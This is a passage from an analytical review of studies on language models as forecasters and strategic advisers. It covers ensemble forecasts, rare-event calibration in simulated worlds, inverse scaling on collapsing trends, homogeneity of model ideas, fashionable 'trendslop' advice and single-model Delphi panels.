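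*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) has better evidence of shared error. Douven asked 15 models how likely statements from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were to be true, and told them not to search the web. On the 94 statements that resolved after every model's training data ended, the models' average forecast had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The average was also no better than chance at ranking true statements above false ones.

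If a forecast contains no useful information, any score above 0.25 comes from straying from 50%. A score of 0.313 means the average forecast was typically about 25 percentage points away from 50% (the square root of the 0.063 excess). The 15 models must have leaned the same way, and quite strongly, on questions they knew almost nothing about, because unrelated errors would mostly have cancelled and left the average near 50%.

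Douven then used older questions to learn a weight for each model, which improved the score to 0.241. The weights depended more on how independent a model's errors were than on how accurate it was. But 0.241 is barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and nine of the 15 models received negative weights. Much of the improvement may have come from moving overconfident forecasts closer to 50%. On the 208 statements in the main set, Manifold's prices in August 2025, when the newest models' training data ended, had about half the Brier score of the models' average.

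Combining models seems to help more when they can use recent news, if they are different enough. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, 2026) gave five models research material for 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. They scored forecasts on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made similar forecasts. Grok 4 was only third best on its own, but removing it from the best team of five forecasts lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, since one could largely replace the other. The researchers chose the best of 101 possible teams on the same questions they used to score it, so luck probably inflated these differences.

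A market price may add more variety than another model. In *TimeSeek* (2026), the size of ten models' errors had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.41 with the size of the market's errors. This measure ignores the direction of the errors, which removes much of the shared-outcome effect and would reduce the correlation to zero for the coin forecasters. The model with the lowest correlation was also a weak forecaster, so a low correlation was not enough on its own. On busy markets, Alur and colleagues got the best results by giving their system about a third of the weight and the market price the rest.

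### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

In FutureEval, the team of the ten best bots nearly tied with the Pros in 2026, but a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. That score is like being 23 percentage points off on questions with an even chance. The weaker bots' lack of skill explains only part of the result.

Suppose the evidence on a question supports a forecast of 80%. If 264 weak bots scatter evenly between 60% and 100%, most of them forecast poorly, but their median is still about 80%. If they all miss the crucial article and answer about 55%, the median is about 55%, however good the other ten bots are. Against Pros who forecast 80%, that median would lose about 14 points on average, a little more than the whole field lost. So low skill makes the individual errors large, but the median is this bad only if the errors are also in the same direction.

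That common direction need not be the consensus view. In the example, the weak bots' forecasts are too close to 50%, which is a natural answer for a program that has found nothing useful. Some of the bots also share a design, since nearly all of Metaculus's own 65 use the same prompt.

Human panels show a milder version of the same pattern. Mannes and colleagues examined economists' six-month forecasts of six US indicators from 1969 to 2009. The average of the whole panel had 21% less error than a typical economist, while the average of small groups chosen for their recent accuracy had 26% less. Kohli's panel of nine models became more accurate when any one of six particular models was removed.

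Metaculus could distinguish low skill from shared error by scoring random teams of 10, 50 and 200 bots drawn from the whole field. Larger teams should do much better than smaller ones if the bots are weak but err independently, whereas scores will soon stop improving as teams grow if the bots share their errors. Repeating this with equally accurate bots built on different models would show how much of the shared error comes from the underlying model.

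## Rare events and turning points

A mistake that many models share would do the most harm if it concerned an event that nobody has planned for. A port director who consults a model might get a probability of losing the largest customer that is much too low, or a range for traffic in five years that excludes what actually happens. The model might also never mention an event the director didn't ask about, such as a new canal.

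Models need separate tests for how well they judge a rare event that someone names, how well they give a range, and which events they leave out. They do better than critics expect on named events and worse than critics expect on ranges. There is hardly any evidence on the events they leave out.

### Why tournaments barely register rare events

FutureEval's spring 2026 comparison of bots and Pros included 63 yes-or-no questions. If each had been about an event with a 1.5% chance of happening, there would have been a 39% chance that none of the events happened. In that case, a forecaster who had ruled them all out would have had a perfect score.

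Adding questions only slowly improves a tournament's ability to detect forecasters who underestimate rare events. If an event's true probability is 1.5%, a forecaster who says 1.5% has an expected Brier score only 0.0002 better per question than one who says 0.1%, while the standard deviation of the difference is about 0.0034. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 1,200 unrelated questions. If the second forecaster says 10% instead, a few dozen questions are enough. A tournament can therefore identify a model that overestimates rare events, but it will usually miss one that underestimates them, which is the failure critics worry about.

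Mixing rare events with ordinary questions makes this worse. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the other questions scores 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but has some skill on the other questions, scoring 0.15 on them instead of 0.25, gets about 0.10 overall. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, although a planner might much prefer the first.

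Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals enter a conclave and one becomes pope. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. This forecaster looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the cardinals given a 10% chance became pope.

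### Replaying a world 1,000 times

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) gets around the shortage of rare events by asking models to forecast events in simulated worlds. The researchers run a simulation up to a chosen moment, save it, and write a text report on its state and history. A model makes forecasts from the report. The researchers then restart the saved world 1,000 times with different random numbers and count how often each event happens. If a nuclear plant melts down in 15 of the 1,000 replays, the probability of a meltdown is about 1.5%, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. They can compare the model's forecast with that probability rather than wait for a single outcome that might be a fluke.

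For rare events, the researchers used Micropolis, an open-source version of the 1989 game SimCity. They ran 15 of its built-in cities with no mayor and paused each after 20 and 30 game years. At each pause they asked 25 questions about each of four periods, the longest lasting ten game years. The questions covered events such as earthquakes, plane crashes and falls in population. Of the 3,000 questions, 940 were about events that happened in at least one replay but no more than 5% of them.

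Since the true probability q is known, the researchers can score a forecast f by how much worse it does, on average, than q itself. For the Brier score this excess is (f − q)². For the logarithmic score, which depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, it is

q log₂(q / f) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) / (1 − f))

measured in bits. For an event with a probability of 1.5%, the two rules give:

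| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0072 | 0.087 |
| 5% | 0.0012 | 0.025 |
| 1.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.0002 | 0.039 |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 0.087 |

The Brier score penalizes distance in percentage points. If an event's true probability is 1.5%, a forecast of 10% adds about 37 times as much to the expected penalty as a forecast of 0.1% does, compared with forecasting 1.5%, and forecasts of 0.1% and 0.01% score almost the same. The logarithmic score is much more sensitive to proportions. With it, 10% adds only a little over twice as much as 0.1%, 0.01% adds as much as 10%, and a forecast of zero has an infinite expected penalty if the event is possible at all.

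Lee and colleagues scored the rare-event forecasts in bits, but they counted any forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, so the harshest penalties for dismissing an event never applied. The prompt for the city questions also specified Brier scoring, which gives models little incentive to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. Neither scoring rule reflects how much a mistake harms the user. For example, a port may waste some money by preparing for a 10% risk, but it could lose its terminal by ignoring a 1.5% risk.

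### Models overestimate rare events when asked about them

All 24 models in the study overestimated the rare events in the city simulator. Their average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, against a true average of 1.5%. More capable models overestimated them less. The rank correlation between a model's average forecast and its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was −0.68. None of the models beat a forecaster who answered 5% every time, though that forecaster would have had to know that no event in the set was more likely than 5%. A base rate taken from the other cities is a fairer comparison, and 16 of the 24 models beat it.

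In a follow-up with eight models and five cities, forecasts for rare events averaged 15 percentage points too high when each prompt held one question, and 7 points too high when it held 50. Some models seem to have copied the made-up probabilities, 0.65 and 0.03, that the prompt used to show the answer format. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 0.65 to about a quarter of the questions it got one at a time. Removing those answers narrowed the gap between single questions and batches but did not close it. The difference matters in practice because a manager is more likely to ask about one risk than about 50.

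Part of the overestimate comes from how the questions were chosen. Suppose two cities look identical in the report, but a detail the report leaves out gives one a 1% chance of a meltdown and the other 19%. The best possible forecast is 10% for both. Only a meltdown in the first city counts as a rare event, so even a forecaster who gives the best possible forecast appears to overestimate rare events. Results from FreeCiv, the strategy game in the same study, suggest that this effect can be large. The models gave rare events in FreeCiv an average probability of 21%, against a true average of 2%. A base rate taken from the other games averaged 17%, so a forecaster who knew only how similar games had gone would show most of the same apparent overestimate.

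Even with that allowance, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models dismiss rare events. A model that did so would give low estimates, and no model's average was below 5%. The older models that Spiro tested on Metaculus questions leaned the same way, overstating the chance of "Yes".

Overestimating the chance of rare events also causes problems, especially when a planner combines several risks. If ten unrelated risks each have a 1.5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 14%. If a model puts each of them at 10%, that figure rises to 65%. A board that believes the higher figure may abandon a sound plan, and a board that has heard too many such warnings may start to ignore them.

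### Events that stop being rare

The strategy game also shows models making something like the opposite mistake. FreeCiv is an open-source relative of the Civilization games, in which players found cities, discover technologies and fight wars. Lee and colleagues ran eight games with five computer players each, paused each game at turn 60, and replayed it from there 1,000 times, up to turn 210. Hardly any players had captured or destroyed a city by turn 60, but such events became common afterwards.

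The models mostly failed to anticipate this change. On 750 questions whose true probabilities lay between 5% and 95%, they forecast an average of 31%, when the true average was 50%. Their forecasts for events and for quantities crossing a threshold were 21 to 26 points too low. When the question was only which of two players would be ahead, they showed no such bias. In the cases where a model gave less than 10%, the event happened in 44% of replays on average. (This last figure is inflated, because the set leaves out events that really were rare.)

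The models were at a disadvantage because they had only the report on the first 60 turns, whereas the base rate, which averaged 48% on these questions, drew on how the other games had continued. But FreeCiv is a public game that people have written about for years, and a forecaster who knew the game would expect wars to follow the early settlement. The models appear to have given too much weight to a quiet past, much as Shell's planning system did in 1965.

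A model may overestimate the probability of an event that stays rare and underestimate the probability of one that is about to become common. Both errors can occur because the model can't distinguish the two kinds of event and gives them similar probabilities. In this game, the correlation between the models' forecasts and the true probabilities of the 750 questions was only 0.19.

### Ranges in the wrong place

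The researchers asked models for percentile forecasts of quantities. A 75th percentile forecast of 300 tiles for a player's territory means the model assigns a 25% chance to more than 300. At the longest horizon in the strategy game, 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile forecast 55.8% of the time.

Lee and colleagues looked for the same error in real data, using weekly measles cases in US states from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine. They gave 28 models the first 12 weeks of case counts from each of 1,339 seasons, counting each state separately, and had them forecast up to 20 weeks ahead. At 20 weeks, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile forecast 82.3% of the time, and every model's rate was above 25%.

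An outcome can fall outside a range because the range is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, helps to separate these explanations. It is the source of the measles forecasts. Its figures for the strategy game use a different set of questions, at the longest horizon.

| | If well calibrated | Strategy game | Measles, 16 weeks ahead |
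|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes above the median forecast | 50% | 56% | 90% |
| Outcomes above the 90th percentile forecast | 10% | 39% | 79% |

In the strategy game, the models' central estimates were about right, but their ranges extended far too little above those estimates. In the measles forecasts, the whole range was too low. Widening it slightly would have helped little, because the models had predicted a much smaller epidemic.

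A planner could make a serious mistake in either case. A hospital that has enough beds for the 90th percentile of forecast demand expects to run out one time in ten, but if its forecasts were like those for measles, it would run out about four times in five.

### When fast growth breaks

In a May 2026 paper on a different problem, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models made worse forecasts on some series, a pattern known as inverse scaling. This happened when growth sped up and then the trend broke.

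Their clearest test used 50 synthetic epidemics in which cases grew exponentially until an intervention, between day 70 and day 149, cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The models saw the first 60 days as a list of unlabelled numbers and forecast up to 210 days beyond that. The researchers scored each forecast range with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold. For a single-number forecast, CRPS equals the distance from the outcome. More capable models tended to be less accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between capability and accuracy (95% interval −0.83 to −0.26). They recognized the exponential growth and projected it forward, so their forecasts missed by more once cases fell.

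As a control, the researchers used series that grew in a straight line and then had the same kind of drop. More capable models did better on these, with a correlation of 0.61. (In an appendix, the researchers describe this control as showing no relationship, but either way it shows no inverse scaling.) The result was the same when the series never recovered from the drop. More capable models therefore seem to be at a disadvantage only when fast growth comes before the sudden fall.

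The researchers did not test fast growth that continues, where capable models would probably do well. Three of their real datasets, covering COVID-19 cases, US house prices before the crash, and episodes of hyperinflation, have a related weakness, because the researchers chose them knowing that the trend had broken. Correlations ranged from −0.54 to −0.67. Choosing cases this way makes forecasts of continued growth look too high, as with the recessions that economists missed. It doesn't guarantee that more capable models will do worse than others, but it means the results can't be used to estimate how often the effect would hurt a planner.

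The measles data are free of this selection because they include every season with enough data. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (correlation 0.64) and worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41, with an interval from −0.69 to −0.03). The long-range result is fragile, since dropping three Mistral models halves the 16-week correlation to −0.20, which could easily be chance. The researchers found no inverse scaling on influenza, which grew less explosively.

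They also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, before and after post-training. On 100 synthetic epidemics, post-training made the error 210 days ahead at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. This never happened on straight-line series. The larger model also made larger errors on the epidemics. The models continued a list of numbers without any instructions, because models without post-training don't reliably follow a format. People use post-trained models quite differently, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary requests. But the result suggests that post-training can change a model's forecasts as well as the variety of its ideas.

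### Too low on average, and sometimes far too high

Lee and colleagues stress that upper percentiles are too low, while Merrill and colleagues stress that capable models raise them and score worse as a result. An appendix to the earlier paper shows how both findings hold in the same measles data. More capable models gave wider ranges, and fewer outcomes exceeded their 90th percentile forecasts, so by that measure they were better calibrated. Their average scores were worse because only forecasts that are too high can incur an unlimited penalty.

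The loss on a 90th percentile forecast f, when the outcome is y, is 0.9(y − f) if y is above f and 0.1(f − y) if it is below. Suppose ten states each have 1,000 cases. A cautious model forecasts 500 for every state, so its loss is 450 per state and 4,500 in total. A bolder model forecasts 950 for nine of the states, with a loss of 45 on each. For the tenth it projects exponential growth to a million cases, and the loss there is 99,900. The bolder model was closer in nine of the ten states, but its total loss is about 22 times as large.

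Something similar happened with measles forecasts. At 16 weeks, three Mistral models had average errors of around 400 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and one version of Grok had averages above 100,000. A few absurd forecasts probably account for the higher averages, since most of those models' forecasts can't have been that far off.

Yes-or-no questions would not reveal this problem. If the question is whether a state will have more than 500 cases, forecasts of 2,000 and a million both become "almost certainly" and get the same Brier score. Merrill and colleagues converted the measles forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts at nine thresholds, and more capable models did better at all nine. A model could therefore do very well on FutureEval's yes-or-no questions and still occasionally produce ruinous forecasts of quantities.

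The papers conflict on one point. In the strategy game, Merrill and colleagues found that more capable models gave worse ranges at the longest horizon (correlation −0.42). In the later study of the same game, more capable models gave better ranges at every horizon, with an overall correlation of 0.59. The two studies used different models and questions. In the earlier study, this inverse scaling was strongest for each player's treasury, which usually crashed at some point. The later study did not ask for a range for the treasury. So inverse scaling seems limited to quantities that grow fast and then collapse, rather than being a general flaw of long-range forecasts.

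Both studies mostly ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, and without news or tools. More reasoning did not help much where the researchers tried it. On 200 questions from the strategy game, five of seven models improved at the next higher setting, but all seven still did worse than a forecaster who always answered 50%. Three capable models forecast measles about as badly at long range with extended reasoning as without it. In the earlier strategy-game study, inverse scaling was if anything stronger among models that reasoned. These checks were small, and neither study included OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

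### Knowing that a trend could break

Unlabelled numbers contain little evidence that a trend will turn. When the researchers named the country and start date for the COVID-19 data, inverse scaling disappeared and the correlation rose from −0.49 to 0.39. Naming the city weakened inverse scaling for house prices, but naming the episode made no difference for hyperinflation.

Ignorance of the crises doesn't explain the failure on hyperinflation. When the researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy during each of the 12 episodes, 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices from data for 1985 to 1989, even wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty". It continued "But following the trend", and gave median forecasts about seven million times higher than the eventual outcome.

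This is a single example, which the researchers presumably chose because it is striking. Still, it resembles the response to Wack's oil scenarios at Shell. Mentioning an alternative does not help much if the final number doesn't reflect it, and a reader who saw only the model's reasoning might think the number accounted for reform.

Models do respond when told that a turning point is coming. In a third simulation, Lee and colleagues described an epidemic in a town of 5,000 people and added one sentence about a vaccination campaign on day 21. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and 22 of them forecast more accurately than they had for the same town without a vaccine. The simulation covered only four epidemics, but the models clearly didn't just continue the curve.

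The models also revised their forecasts in response to news in the strategy game, sometimes too much. The researchers revealed one fact about the next 30 turns, such as a player losing three cities, and asked the same question again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved in the right direction about nine times in ten. But across all the questions they moved by 17 points on average, when the facts had shifted the true probabilities by only 7, and their new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones. The economists that An and colleagues studied revised too little. A model that stayed close to its first forecast would do the same, but these models generally did not.

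### Events that nobody asks about

In each of these tests, a researcher wrote the question, so the possibility of an event such as a city's meltdown was already in the prompt and nobody had to notice it. By contrast, Wack's team at Shell had to think of the supply cut before it could warn anyone.

A simulated world would be a good place to test this. Researchers could give a model the report on a city and ask which ten events would most change its population over the next ten years. They could then find the replays in which the population collapsed and check whether the model had listed the cause. The test should also count false alarms, or a model could pass by listing every disaster in the game. People should get the same task, since they wouldn't necessarily think of more.

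Forecast ranges offer some indirect evidence in the meantime. A forecaster who can't name what will go wrong can still allow for it by making the range wider. The strategy-game and measles forecasts left too little room above their central estimates, and some models left too little room below theirs for hyperinflation. These ranges would not have protected a user who never asked about a particular cause.

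### What a planner would see

If the port's director asks about a specific disaster, such as a fire that closes the terminal for a year, the model probably won't dismiss it. It is more likely to overestimate the probability than underestimate it, particularly if it is a weaker model. These results contradict the claim that models reinforce the official future by dismissing named rare events. However, when an event has hardly happened so far but is about to become common, such as customers leaving once a rival opens, the model may rely too heavily on the years when it was rare.

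The charge is much stronger if the director asks how much traffic to expect in five years. The model is likely to project the recent trend and give a range that is too narrow or in the wrong place. If traffic has been growing faster every year, a more capable model may follow that growth further, and its forecast could be much too high if the growth ends. The numbers are then based on the official future, even if the accompanying text lists everything that could go wrong.

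## How uniform models' ideas and strategic advice are

The port's director may also want ten ways to replace the lost customer, a recommendation on the terminal, or a few scenarios for 2031. Variety matters more in this work than in forecasting, because an idea for attracting shipping lines loses much of its advantage if every port in the region gets it, while no port is worse off because others have the same accurate forecast.

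Models keep repeating a few ideas, and different models often repeat the same ones. It is much less clear that their ideas are more uniform than people's, or that their uniform advice is wrong.

### How researchers measure variety

Most studies use *text embeddings*. An embedding model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Researchers then compare two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

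(a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0. The average score over all pairs of answers to the same request measures how repetitive the answers are.

A similarity score takes little compute, but it reflects topic, vocabulary and format as well as ideas. "Cut our fees to keep the customer" and "Raise our fees, even if we lose the customer" are opposite strategies in nearly the same words, so they would probably score as very similar. "Charge less" and "Offer the shipping line a rebate" might score lower, although they amount to the same advice.

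The alternative is to sort the answers by idea and count the ideas. A plain count treats an idea that appears once like one that appears 90 times, so researchers often use an effective number instead. If a share pᵢ of the answers contains idea i, this is

exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Two equally common ideas give an effective number of 2. The number is almost the same, 1.9, when 80% of answers suggest a rebate and two other ideas get 10% each, so the share of the most common idea should appear alongside it. The number also depends on how broadly the person sorting the answers defines an idea. "Automate the cranes" and "automate the gates" could count as one idea or two.

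### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, about 15% of which asked for brainstorming. They then gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model.

Among the 25 models in the main results, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page, though this is less surprising because the same company makes both.

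Making the models choose words more randomly reduced the similarity only a little. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature setting from 1 to 2, which evens out the probabilities of the possible next words. For example, a model that gave Shakespeare 90% and Marlowe 10% would then give them 75% and 25%. To keep the text coherent, the researchers used min-p sampling, which discards any word less than a tenth as likely as the top word. Fewer similarity scores exceeded 0.9, but 61% still exceeded 0.8. This randomness acts on one word at a time, and a different word often leads to the same idea.

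### What a similarity of 0.8 means

Newer models don't seem to have become more varied. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models, mostly more recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors on 12 topics. The average similarity between responses from the same model was 0.805, in line with the original result.

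Schaeffer and colleagues accept the measurement but dispute what it means. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those of randomly paired answers, which fell between 0.1 and 0.2. Those random pairs mostly answered different requests, so any two sensible answers to the same request would score higher. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs only as a reference for the scale.

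For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer and colleagues paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request. Half of these pairs had similarity scores above about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. So the lowest average between two models in the original study, 0.71, is about what different ideas would produce. Schaeffer and colleagues still find some excess similarity, because scores above 0.8 were two to three times as common in the original study as among their different-idea pairs. That ratio is rough, since the original figure comes from comparing answers from the same model, while theirs comes from a mix of answers from 43 models.

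An average similarity score also doesn't show how many different ideas the answers contain. Suppose the average is 0.805 and pairs of answers with different ideas score 0.70. If pairs with the same idea score 0.85, then 70% of pairs share an idea. If same-idea pairs score 0.95, only 42% do.

Counting the ideas gives a clearer result for one request, a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues reported that the answers formed two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a Claude model label what each answer compared time to. In the answers that Jiang and colleagues shared from 43 models, 90% used a river and only 3% used weaving. Among the 15 mostly newer models, 81% used a river. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that there weren't two clusters, but their correction makes the answers look more uniform. However, time was one of the least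 varied of their 12 topics.

Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a varied crowd might also make that comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most submissions came from language models.

*Artificial Hivemind* mostly covers everyday writing. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) comes closer to strategy work. For this paper, researchers gave 12 models from four companies the full text of scientific papers and asked for new hypotheses that would extend them. Hypotheses from different companies' models were nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model. Hypotheses about the same paper share a subject, which raises the similarity scores on both sides of this comparison. The result is therefore decent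 evidence that asking a second company's model adds little more variety than asking the first one again, but it can't show how many different hypotheses there were.

### Asking for something less obvious

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five rewordings of their request. In one, they told the model it was a poet who avoided clichés, and in another, they told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

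The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance (p = 0.39). The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify also roughly doubled, to between 39% and 45%. These answers may have been new ideas or only obscure ones, and nobody rated their quality. A manager can probably avoid the most obvious suggestion this way, but may not get many more ideas to choose from.

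If another model then picks from the list, its choices may not match people's preferences. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared their average ratings with scores from language models and from the reward models that developers use in post-training. The scores matched the ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good. Some of this drop is statistical, because small errors affect the order more when ratings barely differ, which lowers any judge's correlation with them. Researchers could test whether models are worse than people at judging close calls by checking how well one group of raters predicts another group's average on the same answers.

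### Fashionable advice

Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Natalia Levina tested the strategic advice of seven leading models in research that Harvard Business Review published in March 2026. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *AI Strategy Consulting*, they gave the models a series of choices between two strategies. One choice was between differentiation (selling something distinctive) and commodification (competing on low cost). Others were between using AI to augment workers and using it to automate their jobs, and between favouring the long term and the short term. They varied the company, from start-up to conglomerate, and the wording of the request. Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, puts the total at 15,000 simulations.

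On most of the seven choices, the models consistently preferred the same option. Almost all recommended differentiation. They also favoured the long term and nearly always preferred augmentation to automation. Rewording the request or asking for pros and cons often didn't remove the preference, and describing the company in detail weakened it only modestly. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Levina concludes that models choose fashionable ideas over strategies that fit the company.

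The models disagreed on whether to explore new opportunities or exploit existing strengths. ChatGPT leaned towards exploring, while others leaned towards exploiting. When the researchers didn't force a choice, the models often recommended doing both. Most managers don't force a choice either, so they may see this kind of uniform advice more often than the kind in the headline. This advice has its own risks, because a company that tries to be both distinctive and cheapest may end up as neither.

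### When the same advice suits most companies

Giving every company the same answer is a fault only if the right answer differs between companies and the model has enough information to tell them apart. Suppose differentiation is the right strategy for 70% of companies. An adviser who knows nothing else about each company should recommend it every time, and will be right 70% of the time. One who recommends it to a random 70% of clients will give more varied advice but be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

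Even useful information may not change the advice. Suppose the adviser learns that the company has unusually low costs, and that such costs are twice as common among companies that should compete on price as among those that should differentiate. The odds in favour of differentiation fall from 7:3 to 7:6, so its probability drops from 70% to 54%. An adviser forced to choose would still recommend differentiation, even after taking the fact fully into account. If low costs were three times as common among companies that should compete on price, the probability would be 44% and the advice should change. Asking each model how confident it was would have helped to distinguish a model that ignored the company's situation from one that gave it too little weight to change the outcome.

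The preference for the long term is harder to defend. According to the Duisburg-Essen summary, models recommended long-term strategies even when short-term measures could be critical to survival. A company that will run out of cash in two months needs to deal with that first. Cases like this, where most experienced managers would accept the same answer, would be a much better test than choices where either option might be right.

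The published summaries mention no answer key, no later results for companies that followed either strategy, and no answers from human consultants to the same questions. Levina compares the models to a new MBA graduate or junior consultant who repeats what is popular, which is a reasonable guess about consultants but not a measurement of them. Consultants follow fashions too, so without their answers, a manager can't tell from the study whether paying for human advice would bring more variety.

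The wording of the options may also have influenced the result. Few people would choose "commodification" for their own company, though many successful companies sell a standard product more cheaply than their rivals. Romasanta and colleagues attribute the preference to the positive and negative associations that such words have in business writing. Researchers could repeat the test with plain descriptions of what the company would do. If the preference shrank, the models would mainly be reacting to the labels, and managers could avoid much of the problem by leaving those labels out.

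Leaving context out of a request can also shape the answer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had models make pairwise choices in several settings, including school and the discussion site Reddit. The models' rankings on a trait changed with the setting. When the researchers gave no setting, the models reasoned in formal, hedged prose, much as they did for school. A model asked to choose between two strategies without further context may likewise write something closer to a business school essay than to advice for a particular company.

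Models can agree with each other and still tailor their advice to each client. In household finance, *AI Financial Advice* (2026) found that different models gave very similar recommendations. Those models could still advise a young couple differently from a retiree, and they could be right to agree in each case. The strategy study is more worrying because the models' advice also varied little from one company to another.

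### One company, five answers

Models disagree more when the case is detailed and the question is how much to do. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) describes a simulated company with enough cash for 8.2 months and four business units, one of which runs a platform in a fast-growing market. Four simulated executives give conflicting advice. For example, the marketing chief wants to move 20–25% of resources quickly, while the finance chief warns that a large shift could trigger a review by lenders. Each model then decides how much to move.

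| Model | Share of resources moved | Benchmark's score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 21% | 54 | The chance to grow matters most |
| Gemma | 14% | 82 | Fund the platform now, defer the rest |
| GPT-OSS | 12% | 85 | Lenders' concerns outweigh urgency |
| Qwen | 7% | 68 | Financial stability |
| Nemotron | 6% | 61 | Operational stability |

A board that moved 21% would be taking a very different risk from one that moved 6%, so these models didn't all give the fashionable answer. But the researchers chose this case to illustrate how models diverge, so it doesn't show how often they do. Some of the spread may also be chance, if the same model would give a different figure on another run.

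The scores come from the benchmark's own grading, so they don't settle who was right. Some business decisions do have a correct answer, though. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, used a classic one, in which a seller must order stock before knowing demand. If unsold goods are worthless, the most profitable order is the one that covers demand with probability

(price − cost) / price

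A seller who charges $10 and faces demand equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 should order 80 items if each costs $2 and 20 if each costs $8. People tend to order too few high-margin items and too many low-margin ones. The models made the same mistakes. They also adjusted their orders to recent demand significantly more than people did, ordering more after a good period and less after a bad one.

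This experiment has a correct answer and a human comparison, which the published summaries of the strategy study lack. The models made a common human error instead of following the evidence, and they exaggerated part of that error. However, the task is far narrower than choosing a strategy, and Liu and colleagues found that structured prompts with explicit rules reduced the problem.

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, 2026) argues that AI can do strategy if people find ways to make strategy verifiable, but not if a chief executive just asks a chatbot for the next move. The Kickstarter test is one example of making strategy verifiable, and the port could similarly test proposals on one berth or one shipping line.

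### One model playing a panel of experts

A planner who wants several views can ask one model to play several people. This is an inexpensive imitation of the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer questions separately, read an anonymous summary of one another's reasons, and revise their answers over several rounds. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, to play a panel of 50 experts in 40 roles.

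Giving the model a different job title has little effect on its answers. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, built panels of five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and used them to repeat studies in which human experts had estimated risks. The figures below come from a study of how much AI would help ransomware attackers.

| Average difference between estimates | First round | After discussion |
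|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

After the five personas read a summary of the panel's views, their answers were nearly identical. A planner who saw only the final round might mistake this for agreement among five experts. Even before the discussion, changing the model affected the answers more than changing the persona did.

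In another study, Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five specialist personas with five copies of a generic superforecaster persona. The panel's estimates moved by only 2 to 3 percentage points, so the specialists' backgrounds evidently added little. Two panels of human experts had differed by 16.6 points on the same questions. Some of that human disagreement was surely error, so less disagreement isn't always worse.

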